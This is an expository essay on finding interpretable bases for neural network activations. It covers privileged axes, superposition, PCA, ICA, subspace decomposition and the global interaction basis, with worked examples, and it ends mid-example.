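# Finding interpretable bases for neural network activations: global and local interaction bases and their alternatives

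## What it means to choose a basis for a layer's activations

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The list it produces for one input is the layer's activation, and the next layer takes this list as its input. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, produces one such list at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. An activation is a vector in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list.

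Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's activation vectors and weights to work out how it produces its output. The obvious way to begin is to ask what each entry of an activation vector represents. Those entries are the vector's coordinates in one basis, and a layer has infinitely many others. A basis is a set of independent directions, at most as many as the layer has dimensions, in which every activation has exactly one set of coordinates. Researchers disagree about which basis makes a network's computation understandable, and some doubt that any does.

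### Coordinates that leave the output unchanged

If a layer has activation f = (2, 1) and the next weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the next layer receives Wf = (4, 1). Rotating the axes with the matrix R, whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), changes the activation to Rf = (0.4, 2.2). Multiplying W by the inverse rotation compensates for this change. The new matrix WR⁻¹ has rows (−1, 2) and (−0.8, 0.6), and applying it to (0.4, 2.2) gives (4, 1) again. This works for every input because R⁻¹R is the identity.

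Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the trick for any invertible matrix R, not just rotations: f becomes Rf and W becomes WR⁻¹. If R = W, the activation becomes (4, 1), the new weight matrix is the identity, and the weight of 2 that connected the second coordinate to the first output disappears. So the number of connections between two layers depends partly on the basis chosen for them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input. They call a basis non-privileged when nothing in the architecture distinguishes its axes from other directions.

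Some layers do have privileged axes. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, acts on each entry separately and turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating (2, −1) by the R above gives (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). One can still describe the activations after a ReLU in rotated coordinates and correct the next weights accordingly, but one cannot move the rotation to before the ReLU and keep the same network. Apart from renumbering the neurons, the only general freedom is to rescale each one by a positive factor, although in the degeneracy paper Bushnaq and colleagues find more freedom where several neurons switch on and off on exactly the same data.

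In a transformer, the question arises mostly for the residual stream, the running vector to which each component of the network adds its output. No entry-by-entry nonlinearity acts on the stream, but a normalisation step comes before the components that read it. The common normalisation RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so it gives the same result whether one rotates the vector before or after it. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on this property. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, in a single block, the adjusted input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and the output weights restore it afterwards. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so one must first rewrite the network in RMSNorm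 form. Maps that stretch as well as rotate need another step because they change the vector's size. *DOTResize* (2025) factors such a map into a rotation applied before the normalisation and a remainder applied after it. For an idealised class of residual networks without these complications, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two equivalent networks can have all their native coordinates mixed together.

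Training might still favour some axes over others, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random starting points. Directions learned on one copy's residual stream failed on another copy until a single fitted rotation aligned the two, and the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for a weaker effect in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most correlated axis of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is tiny, but the native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs.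 They still scored well below the best rotation the researchers found. The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, since a basis can be random "to first approximation" and still show a preference of 0.02 in correlation. One suspected cause of the preference is the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately during training.

### Why the neurons are a poor default

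Where the axes are privileged, researchers usually call the individual entries neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the illustrative case of a neuron that activates on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition to the definition. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and changing its value must shift the model's behaviour with respect to both. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention heads, which are larger components that move information between tokens, are also polysemantic.

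The axes can still be meaningful when neurons are polysemantic. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit may code for several things and still be more selective for some of them than a random mixture of all units would be. But polysemanticity does make neurons a poor final choice of basis, because someone who sees the neuron in the example activate cannot tell which of its four triggers is present.

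### As many features as dimensions, or more

Researchers instead hope to find features, the variables that the network computes with. Most methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength on that input. This leaves open how many features there are, and Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) distinguish two answers in *The Local Interaction Basis*.

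One hypothesis is that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but the features don't align with the neurons. Neurons would then look polysemantic because each neuron axis overlaps with several feature directions, and the right change of basis would recover every feature.

The other hypothesis is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not independent. This works because few features are active on any one input. A basis has too few directions to include every feature, so one needs an overcomplete dictionary, a set with more directions than the layer has dimensions. Coordinates are then no longer unique. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane, the activation (1, 1) is either one unit of each of the first two or one unit of the third alone. The usual rule for choosing between descriptions is sparsity, which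 means using the one with fewer active directions, here the third direction alone. Elhage and colleagues write the feature directions as the columns of a matrix D and define the representation as being in superposition when DᵀD has no inverse, as must happen when D has more columns than rows.

They also showed that superposition arises in very small networks by training a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the model represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so each active feature also produces a weak signal along its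 neighbours' directions. This interference does little harm because neighbours are rarely active together. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

Superposition in large language models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose although the features did not outnumber the neurons, and they note that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even without superposition. Superposition could also occur in some subspaces and not others. In the local interaction basis paper, Bushnaq and colleagues chose to test the first hypothesis because overcomplete methods, of which sparse autoencoders are the best known, add complexity, but this is not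 evidence that the hypothesis is true.

### The linear algebra in one small example

Suppose a two-entry layer produces four activations over a dataset: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each vector by its own transpose and averaging the results gives the Gram matrix G, with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The diagonal holds the mean square of each entry, and the off-diagonal 1.5 is positive because the two entries tend to rise and fall together. A covariance matrix is the Gram matrix of the activations after subtracting their mean. The mean here is zero, so the two matrices are equal.

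An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of G lie along the two diagonals of the plane. The eigenvalue is 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the mean square of the activations is four times as large along the first diagonal as along the second. Principal component analysis (PCA) orders directions by the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

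The singular value decomposition is similar, but it applies to any matrix, square or not. It splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The axes on the input side are the right singular vectors, and the stretching factors are the singular values. If the four activations are the rows of a matrix, its right singular vectors are the same two diagonals, and its singular values are 4 and 2. Squaring these values and dividing by the number of data points, which is four, gives the eigenvalues 4 and 1 again.

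Whitening rotates the activations onto the eigenvectors of G and divides each new coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, here 2 and 1. The Gram matrix of the result is the identity, so every direction has the same mean square and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitened data stays white under any further rotation, so one can choose that rotation to satisfy some other criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues also show in the degeneracy paper that if the layer was first scrambled by an arbitrary invertible R, whitening removes all of the scrambling except a possible rotation or reflection.

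The Jacobian describes how a layer's activations affect a later layer. It is the matrix of derivatives of the later layer's values with respect to the earlier layer's values, on one input. For a purely linear step, it is the weight matrix. If a ReLU follows the W of the first example, the Jacobian varies with the input. On f = (2, 1), both outputs are positive and the Jacobian is W. On f = (3, −1), the second output is negative before the ReLU, so the second row of the Jacobian is zero.

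### What people ask of a good basis

Four demands recur in this literature:

- A person should be able to name the features. This is the point of the exercise, but it is an unreliable test. Elhage and colleagues remark that a network that predicts protein folding might use a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.
- The basis should contain no directions without effect. A direction can be idle because the activations never vary along it, or because nothing later depends on it. If two entries are equal on every input, for example, each neuron in the next layer depends only on the sum of its two weights for them, and the difference between the entries is a coordinate one can drop.
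- Features in neighbouring layers should interact as little as possible, so that one can follow a piece of the computation without holding the whole network in mind.
- The basis should not depend on arbitrary choices of parameters. Two networks that differ only by the R and R⁻¹ of the first example compute the same thing and ought to yield the same features. Bushnaq and colleagues use the word degeneracy for the general freedom to change parameters without changing behaviour. They conjecture that a description cleared of it will be easier to interpret.

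These demands can conflict. Choosing R = W reduced the interactions to one per coordinate, but only by using the inputs to the next layer's neurons as coordinates, and these may be as polysemantic as any others. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that their local interaction basis had sparser interactions than principal components in some cases, but its features were no easier to interpret. Sparse activation is also an unreliable proxy for interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with "e" that leaves out "elephant" because a separate elephant feature already covers it. Leaving it out makes the dictionary sparser but the "e" feature harder to describe.

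The goals of finding nameable features and isolating idle directions can also conflict, because a layer can represent a recognisable property that no later computation uses. Even independence from parameters has a drawback. If a ReLU has made the neuron axes special, or training has tilted the features slightly towards them, a method that treats all coordinate systems alike discards that information.

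## Choosing a basis from the activations alone

The least compute-intensive way to choose a basis is to run the network on a large sample of data, record one layer's activations, and look for structure in them. This ignores everything the network computes after that layer. Different methods look for large variance, distributions that are far from a bell curve, or groups of coordinates that vary independently of each other. Keeping the neuron axes requires no calculation.

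### Keeping the neuron axes

A ReLU gives a reason to use the neuron axes as a basis, but nothing comparable favors the coordinates of the residual stream. Yet in large transformers, a few of these coordinates reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so no coordinate would stand out.

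Their test uses kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which is large when a few values lie far from the mean. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian (the bell curve), and so do the entries of a sum of such directions. If features point in random directions, the entries of one activation should therefore have a kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value. In a model with 200 million parameters, the average kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis above 3 means that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out special axes, because features that are themselves Gaussian could also produce it.

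They then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. They also ruled out rounding error, because rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. The kurtosis of the stream fell to 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers use for their calculations. The remaining candidate was the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately.

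In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested the optimizer's effect directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the activations rose above 100. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near 0, although that model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. I doubt that anything other than Adam is the main cause of the high kurtosis in a model of this size, but the evidence from larger models is less clear.

 

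In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained with Muon, an optimiser that processes each weight matrix as a whole and that they describe as eliminating privileged bases. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), their 1.4-billion-parameter model tolerated compression to 4-bit numbers much better than a comparison model trained with Adam. But they also changed the normalisation and the embeddings, and *Survey of Optimizers* cautions that the effects of these changes must be separated from the optimiser's.

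An outlier coordinate shows that training treated the coordinates unequally, but it may not represent anything a person could name. The neuron axes are a sensible first choice in the hidden layer of an MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention in each transformer layer), and elsewhere they are mainly a baseline.

### Principal components

The first k principal components give the best k-dimensional linear approximation of the centred activations, measured by mean squared error. PCA is therefore the right tool for finding how many dimensions a layer uses and which ones can be discarded. Bushnaq and colleagues use it as the first step in constructing the local interaction basis, dropping the directions with almost no variance and whitening the rest.

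PCA is less suited to finding features. Its components depend on the scale of the coordinates. If one coordinate varies 20 times as widely as the others, it has 400 times their variance, and the first component points almost along it. The components are also perpendicular by construction, while features need not be. Suppose two independent features of variance 1 lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Each eigenvector mixes the two features equally.

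PCA can fail even when the features are perpendicular. For example, two independent features might lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each taking the value √10 or −√10 with equal probability 10% of the time and zero otherwise. Each has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity. It remains the identity under any rotation, so every direction has the same variance and PCA cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others. Software will still return two axes, but they will depend on sampling noise.

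### Independent component analysis

A plot of these activations would show the right axes, because on average 81% of the points lie at the origin, 18% lie elsewhere on one of the two axes, and only 1% lie off both. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds such axes by whitening the data and then searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. It does this because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

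Excess kurtosis quantifies this. Along a true axis, the mean fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the variance is 1, so the excess kurtosis is 10 − 3 = 7. At 45 degrees, the coordinate is (a + b)/√2 for features a and b. Its mean fourth power is (10 + 6 + 10)/4 = 6.5, where the 6 is six times the product of the two variances, so the excess kurtosis is 3.5. At an angle θ, it is 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is largest on the true axes and smallest halfway between them. ICA therefore recovers the axes up to order and sign. Kurtosis here is computed across data points along one direction, whereas in the test for privileged axes it is computed across the coordinates of one activation.

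Whitening also handles features that aren't perpendicular. For example, it makes the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation. But ICA can't find that rotation if the features are Gaussian, because whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution in every direction.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small and two models with about 2 billion parameters, using a million activations per layer. They used FastICA, a standard algorithm that replaces the fourth power with a function less sensitive to extreme values. At first it converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 raised this to 8 but discarded the activations' sizes. Accepting a fit once 95% of the components had settled raised it further, to 10. On the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded, which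 yields useful directions but not a full basis.

Annotators then examined 150 randomly chosen components and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. One component responds to the word "after", but its response almost vanishes when "when" replaces that word. Another tracks discussion of video games. A simple classifier also consistently detected concepts better from a few ICA coordinates than from a few PCA coordinates. The components may be easy to label partly because ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han found that the most non-Gaussian components tend to need the least context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50, and a component that responds to a single word is easy to label.

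### Splitting the space into subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions. They start from the idea that some features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token may be "the" or "a" but never both, so a network can pack the directions for all possible previous tokens into a few dimensions with little interference. The topic of the text can occur with any previous token, so it needs separate dimensions. Each block then acts like a variable in a program, and the features inside it are the values the variable can take.

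The method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activations and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks. It finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each block and adjusts the rotation to reduce the average distance. For example, three mutually exclusive features might lie in a horizontal plane and two more on the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, every point falls on one of three lines, so nearest neighbours tend to be close. A block that combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis mixes the two groups, and its points scatter over a whole plane, where neighbours are farther apart. To set the block sizes, the method starts with small equal blocks and merges any pair that remains strongly dependent.

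In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly. To test the method on GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had traced. At one point, for instance, the residual stream holds the identity of the previous token. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from an input that had a different previous token, and measured how much the output changed. If the blocks are right, one of them should account for most of the effect.

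They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block has nearly all of the effect. Averaged over five tests, including versions adjusted for block size and variance, their method scored 0.71. Two versions of PCA scored 0.38 and 0.32, while the neuron axes and a random rotation both scored 0.21. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, but the gap is still wide. The neuron axes scored no better than a random rotation, which is a further reason not to rely on the stream's native coordinates.

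They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text falsely claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked it to complete the same claim. The model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics". One block of 256 dimensions affected only the recall, and one of 64 dimensions mattered for the copying. Nobody has traced the full circuits in this model, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 tests. The method suits questions about where a network stores a variable. It is coarse because the blocks start at 32 dimensions or more, and finding individual features still requires choosing directions within a block.

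### Singular vectors of the weights

One can also choose directions without recording any activations. The singular value decomposition of the weight matrix that reads from a layer ranks the layer's directions by how much the matrix scales them. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) scales the direction (0.38, 0.92) by 2.41 and the perpendicular direction (0.92, −0.38) by 0.41. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the output-side singular vectors give the directions.

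In a language model, one can multiply such a direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, then list the highest-scoring tokens. Many of the lists from GPT-2 Medium have a clear theme. One direction in a late attention head has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The list for the strongest direction, though, is often just the most common words. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the decomposition to MLP weights as an alternative to training an extra network, and *Beyond Components* uses it to separate independent computations within a single attention head or MLP.

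This is a quick way to inspect one component, but the ranking can mislead. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their singular vectors, just as PCA can't separate directions with equal variance. A low-ranked direction may still matter, as the title of *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) indicates. The weights also don't show which inputs occur, so the matrix may strongly stretch a direction along which the activations never vary. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, choosing R = W turns the matrix into the identity, whose singular values are all 1.

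### Variance that nothing uses

Methods that use only the activations can't identify which directions matter to the next layer. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer uses only their sum, which is the absolute value of x. If x takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, the activations are (0, 3), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Their variance is 2.5 along (1, −1) and 0.5 along (1, 1). PCA therefore puts (1, −1) first, even though the next layer doesn't depend on it. Whitening makes the two variances equal, but neither whitening nor any other operation on these four points can show which direction the network uses.

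Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use cases like this to make a general argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the point cloud, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In their version of the example, ten neurons together approximate x², but the next layer uses only one of the ten dimensions. The other nine are by-products. In a large network, thousands of such calculations may overlap. The by-products would still respond to recognisable inputs, because they belong to circuits that process those inputs, so a researcher could easily mistake them for features of the model.

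Structure in the activations can also come directly from the data. If every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a version of that curve even if the network processes x and y separately. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides evidence that this matters in practice. It reports that sparse autoencoder features from trained and random transformers get similar scores on these metrics. A random transformer has learned nothing, so an interpretable feature in it isn't evidence of what a network learned in training.

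In a third example, each object is red or blue and square or round. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, but a method that favours few active features will return four combined features such as "red square", since only one of them is active at a time. The activations fit both descriptions, so we have to examine the later layers to tell which one the network uses.

Some readers of the essay objected that a layer's activation is a good place to start because it contains everything the network needs for its prediction. Another objection was that "red square" is informative to a person even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the neuron axes also contain all the right information in recombined form, and that the whole task is to work out the right combinations. This answer is fair if the goal is to reconstruct the computation,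 but weaker if the goal is only to learn which concepts a layer represents, because a list of recognisable concepts is useful for that and a list of raw neuron values is not.

A more practical reply is to find candidate directions first, then change the activation along each one to see whether the output responds. One objection is that a direction merely close to a true feature would also produce a response, and that the correct response is often unclear. But an intervention can still reveal a direction that does nothing, such as (1, −1) in the two-neuron network. Huang and Hahn went further by testing on GPT-2, where they had independent knowledge of the circuits. Their tests show that a method based on activations alone can sometimes find parts of the space that the network uses.

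The authors accept that their argument is not conclusive, and point to the "may" in their title. They mainly recommend including information about how the network uses its activations before choosing the features. In the two-neuron example, the derivative of the next layer's value with respect to the activations is (1, 1) on every input, which identifies the right direction. One reader found that the same approach works for x², where a PCA of the gradients recovers the direction that a PCA of the activations misses.

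## Building a basis from the final layer: the global interaction basis

In the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the derivative of the next layer's value was enough to find the direction that mattered. The global interaction basis extends this idea to any hidden layer. It ranks directions by combining how much the activations vary along them with how strongly the network's final output responds to changes along them. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in the degeneracy paper, where they call it the interaction basis. They derived it by asking which of a network's parameters affect its behaviour.

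### Parameters that can change without effect

Many settings of a network's parameters produce exactly the same function. For example, an attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix W_V and then by an output matrix W_O, and only the product W_O W_V affects the result. Doubling every entry of one matrix and halving every entry of the other leaves this product unchanged, so the individual entries that someone might try to interpret are partly arbitrary.

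Researchers know about this case and work with the product instead. Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to have further freedoms that depend on what the network has learned. They base this on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same function. The theory describes how quickly the volume of parameter space with loss below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero. In the simplest case, N_free of the N parameters can vary without changing the loss and each of the others adds a quadratic term to it, so the volume is proportional to ε^((N − N_free)/2). Solutions with more free parameters occupy more volume, so a Bayesian learner is more likely to end up at one, and the theory predicts that they generalise better. These predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real training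 may not reach. They are a reason to look for degeneracy but don't show how much a given network has.

The training loss itself is a poor tool for this search. Two classifiers can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, and a network that hasn't finished training isn't at a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original:

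L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the network's actual parameters, θ is any other set of parameters, and the sum runs over the n inputs in the dataset. The loss is zero at θ*, and any other parameters with zero loss give the same outputs as θ* on all n inputs. This loss is used only for analysis, not for training. The squared error is an arbitrary choice, and they suggest that KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may suit language models better.

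Requiring a loss of exactly zero would be too strict. In one transformer trained on modular addition, removing some parts improves performance, so the network's exact function includes noise that nobody needs to interpret. One can allow any change that keeps the behavioural loss below a tolerance ε. The number of parameters that count then depends on ε. Suppose a single parameter w gives L_B = 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. At much smaller tolerances the quadratic term dominates and w counts as one parameter, while at much larger ones the quartic term dominates and w counts as half a parameter under the definition used here. How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion, for a model trained several times from different random seeds, is a tolerance about as large as the variance between the runs.

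### Dependent activations and dependent Jacobians

Let f be a layer's activation, W the next weight matrix, and p = Wf the next layer's preactivations, the values that enter its nonlinearity. The interaction basis removes one kind of freedom on each side of W.

On the input side, the activations may be linearly dependent, meaning some fixed combination c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … is zero on every input. Adding any multiple of c to any row of W then leaves p unchanged, which gives one free parameter for every neuron in the next layer.

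On the output side, the Jacobians may be linearly dependent. For example, if the network's output depends on p₁ and p₂ only through their sum, adding any amount to a weight that feeds p₁ and subtracting the same amount from the matching weight that feeds p₂ leaves the output unchanged. This gives one free parameter for every entry of f. In general, such free parameters exist when some fixed linear combination of the output's derivatives with respect to p₁, p₂ and so on is zero on every input.

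Dependent Jacobians guarantee only that the second derivatives of the loss are zero, and higher-order terms can still restrict which parameter changes leave the loss unchanged. For example, in the network y = w₂w₁x with both weights at zero, changing one weight alone has no effect, but changing both does. The behavioural loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², so it is zero only along the two axes of the weight plane. Counting free parameters from the second derivatives gives two, but the volume of low loss corresponds to only one.

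Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but near-dependence has much the same effect. If the activations have a root-mean-square size of only 0.001 along some direction, changing a weight on that direction by 10 alters the next neuron's input by just 0.01. A weight that can change freely without affecting the output on the training data might still matter on new data. Bushnaq and colleagues answer that most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes unused weights towards zero. A well-trained network should then have near-zero weights on any direction along which the activations did not vary on the training data.

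The third freedom comes from ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised. Suppose two such neurons have preactivations (2, 1) on one input and (−1, −3) on another. Replacing the first neuron's preactivation with the sum of both gives (3, 1) and (−4, −3). After the ReLU, these become (3, 1) and (0, 0), from which the next weights can recover the original outputs, (2, 1) and (0, 0). A block of s synchronised neurons has up to s² free parameters of this kind. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow a similar exchange. Mixing the two neurons is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change the interaction basis's coordinates, but the method has no step that removes this freedom or uses the synchronisation to simplify the connections into the layer.

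Removing these freedoms may give a clearer description, partly because fewer features may interact. For fully connected ReLU networks, the degeneracy paper gives a construction in which each freedom from dependent activations or synchronised neurons eliminates at least one interaction. For instance, if f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on all the data, one can add the weights on f₃ to those on f₁ and f₂, then set the weights on f₃ to zero. However, the interaction basis removes dependent activations and dependent Jacobians, and the construction covers only the first of these. It therefore gives limited support to the idea that the interaction basis will have sparse interactions.

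### Splitting the Hessian into two matrices

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavioural loss with respect to the parameters. It describes how steeply the loss rises as they move away from θ*, and along a free direction it is zero. The weight W_ij multiplies f_j and feeds p_i, so by the chain rule its effect on the k-th output y_k is

∂y_k/∂W_ij = (∂y_k/∂p_i) · f_j

The Hessian entry for two weights W_ij and W_i′j′ in the same layer is then, up to a factor of 2,

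H = mean over x of [ f_j f_j′ · Σ_k (∂y_k/∂p_i)(∂y_k/∂p_i′) ]

This matrix is too large to use directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Bushnaq and colleagues make it manageable with two assumptions. They assume that activations and Jacobians are independent, which lets them replace the average of the product by the product of two averages. They also assume that different layers are independent enough to ignore the entries that link weights in different layers. The result for each layer is

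H ≈ G_jj′ · K_ii′

where G is the Gram matrix of the activations, the mean of ffᵀ, and K is the Gram matrix of the Jacobians, the mean of JₚᵀJₚ with Jₚ = ∂y/∂p.

The two smaller matrices identify the free directions. Take an eigenvector u of G with eigenvalue g and an eigenvector v of K with eigenvalue k. Adding a small multiple of vuᵀ to W changes the layer's output along v in proportion to the activation's component along u, and the approximate curvature for this change is gk. The curvature is zero when the activations never vary along u or when changes along v never affect the network's output. In a layer with 100 × 100 weights, if the activations span 90 dimensions and the Jacobians span 80, only 90 × 80 = 7,200 of the 10,000 directions in weight space have any curvature.

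K describes directions in p, but the aim is a basis for f. Carrying the derivatives back through W gives the importance matrix

M = WᵀKW = mean over x of JᵀJ, with J = ∂y/∂f

For a unit vector v, the number vᵀMv is the mean squared change in the output per unit step along v, to first order. M also has a zero eigenvalue for any direction that W maps to zero.

### Building the basis step by step

The interaction basis makes G and M diagonal at the same time. A single rotation can't usually do this, because the two matrices have different eigenvectors. Whitening solves the problem by turning G into the identity, which stays the identity under any further rotation. The procedure has three steps:

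1. Write G = UᵀDU, where the rows of U are the eigenvectors and D holds the eigenvalues. Whiten the activations, leaving out coordinates whose eigenvalue is zero. This gives f̃ = D^(−1/2) U f.
2. Compute the importance matrix again, now with derivatives with respect to f̃, and write it as VᵀΛV. Rotate f̃ by V.
3. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in Λ, and drop those with eigenvalue zero.

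The complete formula is

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U f

The importance matrix has to be in whitened coordinates because sensitivity alone doesn't determine a direction's effect on the output. If the output has a derivative of 10 along a direction whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.001, the typical effect is 0.01, whereas a derivative of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3 give an effect of 0.3. Whitening multiplies each derivative by the matching standard deviation, so each eigenvalue λ in Λ reflects both.

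The two papers write the last step, rescaling by the importance eigenvalues, differently. The main text of the degeneracy paper uses the same notation as for the whitening, which suggests dividing by √λ. Its appendix multiplies by √λ for the local version of the basis, as do the formulas and pseudocode in the later paper on the local interaction basis. In that later paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define the global version as the same procedure with a different importance matrix. The formula above therefore multiplies. In the README of *rib (LIB)*, the accompanying code library, the developers list four formulas for the basis and describe the one based on Jacobians as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version", so the method was evidently still changing.

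Multiplying and dividing give features with the same directions but different scales. If we multiply, each feature has a mean square of λ and the output has a mean squared derivative of 1 with respect to it, so a feature's size on the data shows its importance. Dividing would make the least important features the largest.

The later paper also subtracts the mean activation before whitening and keeps a separate constant coordinate for it. Otherwise, a neuron with the value 5 on every input would look as active as one that alternates between 5 and −5. In transformers, the averages cover token positions as well as texts. By default, the code treats an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, so on real data a direction with tiny but nonzero variance usually remains after whitening and ranks near the bottom in importance.

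Control engineers use a similar pair of matrices to simplify models of dynamical systems. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies these matrices to small neural networks. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly small changes in the input move the hidden activations, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly the output responds to those activations. The eigenvalues of their product rank directions by both properties, and balanced truncation discards the lowest-ranked directions. The λ values of the global interaction basis are likewise the nonzero eigenvalues of GM. The main difference is that Moon analyses one input at a time, while G and M are averages over a dataset. In Moon's examples, moving to an input that saturates the activation functions shrinks the leading eigenvalue and shifts the leading direction to other neurons. Averaging over a dataset can blend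 such input-specific directions.

### Variance and effect in a small example

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated entries with mean zero, f₁ with variance 9 and f₂ with variance 1, and the network's output is y = 0.1f₁ + f₂. PCA puts f₁ first because it has 90% of the variance of the activations. But the variance of the output is 0.01 × 9 + 1 = 1.09, and f₁ contributes only 0.09 of that, about 8%, so keeping only the first principal component would lose most of the output's variance.

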